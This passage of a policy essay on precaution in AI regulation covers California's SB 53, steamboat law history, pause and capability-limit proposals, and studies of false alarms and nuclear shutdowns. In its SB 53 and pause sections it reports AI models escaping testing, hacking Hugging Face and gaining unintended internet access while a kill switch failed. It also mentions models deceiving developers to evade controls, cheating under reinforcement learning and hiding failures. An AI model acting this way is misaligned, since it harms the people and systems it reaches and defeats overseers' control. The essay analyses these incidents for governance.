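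These are the familiar errors of false alarm and missed harm. But a risk could become hard to control before anybody depends on the technology, unlike in Collingridge's dilemma. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the 2026 edition returns to the dilemma, and proposes "if-then" triggers that would tighten controls automatically when certain abilities or incidents appear.

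Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence can prevent people from ever getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no earlier data on unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Much AI research also depends on money from companies that regulation would affect.

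They argue that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote recent demands for evidence, including Newsom's veto message and a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. They complain that five of those 17, including Li, did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article was later updated with a note that some affiliations were unlisted, but the note did not name them.

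This history supports a narrower conclusion than Casper and colleagues draw. By the 1960s the evidence against tobacco was strong, and the companies were denying it. Evidence about AI catastrophes is much thinner, so people who ask for more may be right that it is missing. The examples are also all cases in which the danger proved real. By contrast, molecular biologists feared in 1974 that recombinant bacteria would cause disease, and better evidence later led them to relax their rules.

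Casper and colleagues' practical proposal is easier to defend. It sets out 15 goals for policies that gather evidence, including registering models, assessing their risks independently and reporting incidents. Most are process rules, which require companies to document and disclose what they do without deciding what they may build. The 2024 article they criticise set a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Bommasani and Li then worked on the California report, which recommends many of the same process rules.

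The disagreement therefore shrinks once the burden of a rule is taken into account. In Kaivanto's model, a regulator needs less evidence to act when acting on a false alarm would do less harm. Requiring a company to publish test results does little harm if the fear turns out to be groundless, so weak evidence can justify that requirement even though it might not justify blocking a model's release.

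In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson objects even to rules that cost little to follow. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then legislate, as they did with the printing press, comic books and video games. He argues that large companies are organised enough to shape the new law and can afford to comply with it. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. He adds that agencies find the rules too laborious to update. Dickinson would rely on general law about fraud, negligence and contracts, which courts can extend to new cases.

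SB 53 partly avoids the problem of entrenchment because its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Dickinson's alternative has trouble with secrecy and very large harms. Smokers were suing tobacco companies by the 1950s, but the companies did not agree to their main settlement with the states until 1998. A court can do little for the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed the developer's assets.

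### Three steamboat laws

The history of steamboats is a test of these arguments, because Congress tried three different laws to address the same danger. In April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. General law had always allowed victims to sue, but explosions were common because owners competed on speed.

Lindsey recounts that an act of July 1838 required inspections but did not define a safe boiler or specify how many lifeboats a boat needed. District judges appointed the inspectors, who applied their own standards. Anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats was barred from the job, so qualified candidates were scarce. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York while racing a rival. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

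Congress passed a second law 33 days later. It listed acceptable boiler materials, required pressure tests, licensed pilots and engineers, and set the number of lifeboats. The law made boats safer, but local officials still enforced it unevenly. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. It had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, far beyond its capacity. More than 1,700 probably died. The third law, in 1871, created a national inspection service that could write safety rules, investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers. Its duties later passed to the Coast Guard.

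Lack of evidence only partly explains why the first law was weak. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had tested boilers with federal money and recommended detailed standards in 1836, but Congress left most of them out of the law. Evidence-gathering rules can fail in the same way if nobody has to use the results.

Lindsey compares SB 1047 to the 1838 law because SB 1047 left important details to a state agency and board. But the successful 1871 law also let an agency settle details. The problem with the 1838 law was that each inspector could decide alone what "safe" meant. SB 53 is closer to the 1838 law than SB 1047 was, because each company writes its own safety plan.

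Congress passed its third law 33 years after its first, and many people died in between. It could learn this way because each explosion destroyed only one boat. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, with no upper limit. After the worst of these, legislators may not get another chance to improve the law.

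### Other states and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law keeps some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models and finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

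Some federal politicians want to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. His order cannot override state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

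Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies sell the same models everywhere and would otherwise have to follow many different laws. SB 53 itself overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk. It also defers to federal law, and California may let companies meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if that standard is at least as strict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, in which he defended state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The tobacco case shows the risk of replacing state rules with a weaker federal one.

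### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the best test of it so far is an incident that it missed. The public cannot yet judge what the law's incident reports have revealed, because they are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 1, 2027.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Wiener calls SB 53's failure to cover the hacks a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

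The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A hack that injures nobody and does modest damage can therefore fall outside all four. SB 1047 would have required reports of autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and of critical failures of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the hack. California's rules for driverless cars let officials act on near misses. Near misses are even more valuable as evidence when the full harm would be a catastrophe.

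OpenAI may have changed its position because it learned from the hack, but Dickinson's theory also predicts that large companies will try to shape the rules that govern them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Department of Technology's first annual advice is due on January 1, 2027. The department must consider which models and developers the law should cover, but it is not required to review the definition of an incident.

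## Limits, pauses and thresholds for the most capable AI models

SB 53 requires large AI developers to describe their precautions, but it does not restrict what they build. Some scientists, campaigners and AI executives want to go further and limit how capable AI models may become. They disagree about where a limit should be and who could lift it.

### From prohibition to resilience

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in October 2025, is the closest thing to a wall in this debate. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Like the Wingspread Statement, it puts the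 burden of proof on developers, but it would not restrict ordinary chatbots. It names the conditions for ending the ban but not who would decide whether they have been met.

Others would slow development down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists the project's four options for pacing a company:

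- a temporary pause on improving its best models, with all its computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a delay, for example nine months, before it can use a new model in its own AI research
- a cap on the risk of catastrophe, for example 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors

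The last option is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe for a year, the chance of at least one would be about 30 percent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting who may build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and that governments should invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find security flaws before attackers do.

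Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the California report. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

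### How a threshold commitment works

Several leading AI companies have adopted a position between prohibition and resilience. They keep developing more capable models but promise stricter safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. A full commitment has four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous ability in advance. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction.
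2. It tests each new model for that ability. Testers might ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the testers cannot rule it out, the company must put specified safeguards in place. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and security against thieves who want to copy the model.
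4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

A test result triggers the stricter rules, so they can take effect before anyone gets hurt. This avoids the problem Rowell and Wiener saw with extreme risks, that the first observed harm may be the catastrophe. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. The company did not have to stop because the safeguards were ready.

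The tests are becoming less useful as models improve. A company can show that a model is below a threshold if the model fails a task that any dangerous model could do. Once models pass, the test can no longer show that they are below the threshold, but it may not prove that they are dangerous either, because real attacks are harder than tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies are close to losing this evidence. They would then have to treat every new model as dangerous or rely on their own judgement.

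### How the commitments have held

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with a model's abilities. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that a company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

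Anthropic's argument about competitors was reasonable, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had needed to stop. OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

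OpenAI nevertheless slowed down in August 2026. It said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the evidence about Astra and the earlier incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face. By September 11 the company had launched Astra. The threshold therefore affected OpenAI's behaviour, but OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough.

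The next pause followed a containment failure rather than a test result. On September 20 an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. The system for shutting the model down also failed, according to the title of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

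The halt lasted only eleven days, but it was real, and no law required it. OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff earlier in September that the company might try to coordinate a pause with rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for companies to slow down together. His call was consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its own commitment in February.

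Companies that agree to slow down need a way to see whether the others are slowing down too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

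### A shared limit and the argument over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one.

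Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Suppose a test text has $N$ tokens, and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes in place $i$. Then

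$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

OpenAI tests how well its models predict internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between those points. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose only from about 37 to 47 percent, although the models' abilities changed enormously.

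Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its model can become more capable without using more computation, but its loss, from which perplexity is calculated, will usually fall. A researcher at the testing organisation METR makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the same article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Regulators would therefore have trouble setting a limit just before a dangerous ability appears.

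Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists several of Kaplan's examples, including these OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

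| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

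The second drawback is that a company can change its score by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a high score. Kaplan would also measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

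Kaplan's examples make a convincing case against using perplexity as the only measure. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two may not disagree much. Comparing companies is harder because each tests its models on its own private code. Outsiders can compare the trends but not the scores.

The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which the two wrote with Ilya Sutskever, was more specific. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, and it called for an international authority that could inspect the most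 powerful systems.

### When a pause reduces the risk

Gan's November 2026 paper models how much a delay can improve safety, which these proposals leave open. (Gan is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits are for a regulator who does not know how dangerous a technology is, whereas Gan's regulator does not know how productive safety research will be.

The model follows one AI company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top experts at almost everything. The company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger models. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its risk at any moment is

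$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model, and $\dot F$ is how fast that capability is rising. $h$ is the danger of operating a model that strong, and $k$ is the danger of each step to a stronger one. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

Slowing down does not help by itself. The company takes the same steps in the end and spends more time operating dangerous models along the way. A pause reduces the total risk only if the company learns enough during it. For a pause at the start, with learning at a steady rate $\sigma$, Gan's calculation implies that it helps if

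$$\sigma H > h_0,$$

where $H$ is the total risk still to come at full speed and $h_0$ is the monthly risk from the model already in use. In Gan's numerical example, $\sigma H$ is about 0.12 and $h_0$ about 0.002, so an early pause is clearly worthwhile. Late in the process, the model in use is far more dangerous and less of the risk lies ahead, so a pause could make things worse.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The delay is limited because a rival might overtake a company that waits longer. In the example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 months in total.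 It has 30 months, including the year of delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

One plan that comes close to this limit is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop the stronger models on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed without the delay, and put the rest into safety. This plan meets both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the example's full-speed case.

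Customers would get no service during those 30 months, and hardly any company could survive that without public money. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the company can instead spend seven and a half months learning and lose only about 4 percent of the value of its services over five years.

These numbers are judgements, not measurements. The 75 percent risk is the AI Futures Project's estimate, whereas Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgements, that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the example is not evidence that a pause would work that well. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules, that lessons from weaker models fully protect against stronger ones, and that the danger ends when development ends. Somebody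 would have to estimate the monthly risk to enforce the ceiling, and the companies' difficulties with much simpler tests suggest that this would be hard.

The structure of the argument still holds. A pause helps only if it comes early enough and the company uses it for research that works. Someone who thinks safety research on today's models will teach little about superintelligence should expect little from a fixed-length pause.

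### If the first failure is final

People who favour restriction argue that trial and error cannot work if the first serious error is irreversible. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody could revise the rules. In the worked example from the economic models, a ban is better than even a small trial when that trial could cause the whole loss.

This applies to AI only if smaller failures come first and resemble the big one. Trial and error has worked on two such near misses, the Hugging Face hack and the September escape, as OpenAI tightened its controls after both. But the incidents also weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 argument that companies will not give AI power over important matters until it has proved reliable in lesser ones. In both cases, the models obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. A more capable model might also hide its first failures, so small, visible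 incidents would not guarantee a warning before a large one.

This is a good argument for setting limits before training as well as before release, since both incidents happened inside the company. It is a weaker argument for the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Scientists could one day reach the consensus that would end the ban if they can learn how to control superintelligence by studying weaker models. But if they can learn this only by building superintelligence, the ban would in practice be permanent, and its supporters would have to defend it as such.

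### What a limit could cost

Opponents of restriction reply, with some justification, that people learn about AI by building and using it. According to Gan, Amodei argues that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, so a long pause in 2020 might have taught them little. But researchers can study and use existing models while a company holds back the next one. The argument therefore supports limits that rise over time, but it does not show that companies need to advance as fast as they can.

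Competition is a more serious problem. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. OpenAI's eleven-day halt used very little of that lead. A ban of several years would use all of it, and the dangerous models might then come from a less careful developer. This makes a long unilateral ban hard to justify, but it does not rule out short pauses or limits that rivals share.

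The third objection is that enforcement concentrates power. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if only a few approved organisations may build powerful AI, society will depend on those organisations and have little protection when one of them fails. This objection is strongest against licences. A ceiling on everyone's models would not give the leading companies a stronger product than their rivals, but it would give inspectors considerable power. A limit on public release alone would concentrate power more than a ceiling would, because companies could keep the strongest models for themselves.

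### Whether a wall could hold

In 1974 a pause on recombinant DNA experiments was possible partly because few laboratories could do them. Similarly, few companies can train a frontier model today, and training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Inspectors would have to watch only large data centres, and Gan cites research suggesting that regulators can detect and monitor large-scale computing and can tell whether it is being used to train models or to serve customers.

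A limit on the largest training runs is therefore technically plausible if the United States and China both support it, but it would become harder to maintain as training became more efficient. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $10^{24}$ after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more computers to keep the same limit on ability. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". A temporary limit would require less than that, but the longer it lasted, the closer it would come to needing such a regime. Inspectors also could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

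The American government has so far preferred voluntary rules. On September 29, 2026, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that provides for independent audits and for protections against AI systems gaining unintended access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman connects OpenAI's proposal to the accord's promise of common safety standards, but the companies would still need to agree on a number and let someone else check it.

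## What comparisons across many cases show

Each side in the debate over precaution argues mostly from examples it has chosen. Supporters cite thalidomide and tobacco, while opponents cite Golden Rice and the drug lag. Such cases show that an error can happen but not how often. Prevented harms are also as hard to see as the losses from false alarms, because when a restriction works, nobody gets hurt and it looks unnecessary. Some researchers have therefore studied long lists of risks instead of famous ones, and others have estimated what would have happened without a restriction.

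### Whether Europe is more cautious than the United States

The dispute over genetically modified crops gave Europe a reputation for caution. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested that reputation on a random sample of risks:

1. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic studies of what people worry about.
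2. They merged duplicates and removed risks from other regions, as well as entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. This left 2,878 risks.
3. They drew 100 of these at random.
4. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers separately scored each risk +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. They then agreed on a joint score and on how confident they were in it.

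The average score was 0.04 when they gave more weight to the scores they were confident about, and −0.02 when they did not. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The patterns for individual risks varied a great deal:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards a stricter Europe | 21 |
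| Shift towards a stricter United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or something more complex | 12 |

The political scientist David Vogel proposed that the United States was more cautious than Europe until about 1990 and less cautious afterwards. An essay in The Regulatory Review makes the same case, citing America's earlier strictness on new drugs, car emissions and ozone-damaging chemicals. Hammitt and colleagues found only a slight shift toward greater European caution. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to three risks in a hundred moving from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

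Their method makes differences hard to find. They had no information on 12 of the risks and scored those as ties. They compared what the rules required, not how strictly officials enforced them. They also weighted every risk equally, so the average could hide a large European lead on a few important risks. Vogel studied prominent risks, so both findings could be correct.

Hammitt and Wiener later helped edit a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which added detailed case studies to the random sample. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a summary with the same title, call the idea that Europe is more precautionary than the United States largely a stereotype, and say each is precautionary about some risks and not others. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, agree with Vogel that his book and theirs together help set an agenda for further research.

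National temperament is therefore a weak explanation for the split over crops. The then-recent BSE scandal and the lack of any benefit to shoppers explain it better. But counting how often each side was stricter does not establish whose policies were right.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments responded to early signs of danger. Most of the 34 case studies describe missed harms, and five describe precautionary action, such as Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed. The agency estimates that acting late on known hazards has caused millions of deaths and cases of disease worldwide. The editors looked for examples of late action, so their cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. For the first volume, in 2001, they also asked industry representatives for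 examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

A chapter of the 2013 volume tries to fill that gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, including many books by critics of regulation, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

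| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics of regulation had every reason to put forward their best examples, so it counts against them that 28 of the risks were real. But the figure of four false alarms depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. A product that was 60 percent likely to be harmless, given the evidence, would still be in the unsettled group. That group includes genetically modified organisms, although the US National Academies concluded three years later that the modified foods on sale were no riskier to eat than other foods. If half of the unsettled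 cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had regulated all of those, there would be 20 false alarms.

The definition also leaves out harmful scares that never led to a rule. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count this scare. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

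Two of the four false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to return as badly as the year before. In 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials had vaccinated about 40 million people when they stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths.

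One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes of their meeting, the advisers never really discussed this. In a later account that Hansen and Tickner cite, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few advisers considered it during a break but rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. The Thames planners face the same difficulty, since a trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

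An older list suggests a higher rate of false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged, with decades of hindsight, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had compiled. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. This list is less biased than one compiled by critics, because its compiler chose the cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. However, Mazur counted mistaken warnings whether or not a government acted on them.

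Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell which warnings were valid. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from officials or campaigners. Exceptions include Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she made as a writer rather than as a working scientist. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

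Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Neither their list nor *Late lessons* supports a ratio of one to the other, because nobody has counted all the occasions when a government could have acted. Their work refutes the claim that precaution is usually needless. It does not show that a restriction was worthwhile, since a government's response to a real risk can cause more harm than it prevents.

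### What closing nuclear plants cost

Nuclear power is the best-studied example. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany immediately closed almost half of its reactors, and within 14 months Japan had stopped all of its own. Economists could estimate the effects because the closures were sudden and unrelated to changes in the cost of electricity.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied Japan's 21 largest cities. When power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fuel, electricity prices rose most where reactors had supplied a large share of the power. Prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. They found that households responded by using less electricity, especially in winter, and that cold months killed more people when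 electricity was expensive.

They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be around 4,600 if the effect was the same everywhere. They cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident.

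That comparison is a poor test of the decision to close the other reactors, because closing them could only reduce the risk of another accident. That reduction is the benefit to weigh against the 1,280 deaths. The evacuation was also a precaution, and its death toll is a further sign that precautions can kill. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about winter deaths but omits the comparison.

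Other economists dispute how the shutdown caused deaths. After the accident, the Japanese government set targets for saving electricity and urged people to meet them. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compares regions and periods with different targets and finds that the campaigns explain most of the fall in electricity use. Deaths rose mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Both mechanisms may have operated, in different seasons. But if the campaigns caused much of the rise in deaths, the government could have avoided some of them even with the reactors off, for instance by telling older people to keep their air conditioning on.

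Germany's nuclear phase-out did harm mainly through air pollution. An early version of the leading study put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from 1,100 extra deaths a year (Marginal Revolution, *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, 2020). The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by burning fossil fuels. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

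A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,000 years, with two very severe accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have had one about every 400 years. If an accident cost €200 billion, the expected cost would be €0.5 billion a year. An accident would have to cost €1.2 trillion for its expected annual cost to reach even the bottom of the range. But two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and supporters of the phase-out also worried about nuclear waste.

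These studies measure the harm caused by switching off a mature technology that people already depended on. Holding back a new technology usually causes less disruption, so the results are a better guide to late restrictions than to early ones.

### Whether adaptive rules adapt

Fewer studies have tested adaptive governance, partly because it is rare. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen published an initial survey of what they called planned adaptation in American environmental, health and safety regulation. They counted a programme only if it committed the government both to revisiting its rules and to producing new knowledge for the review, and they found few that did.

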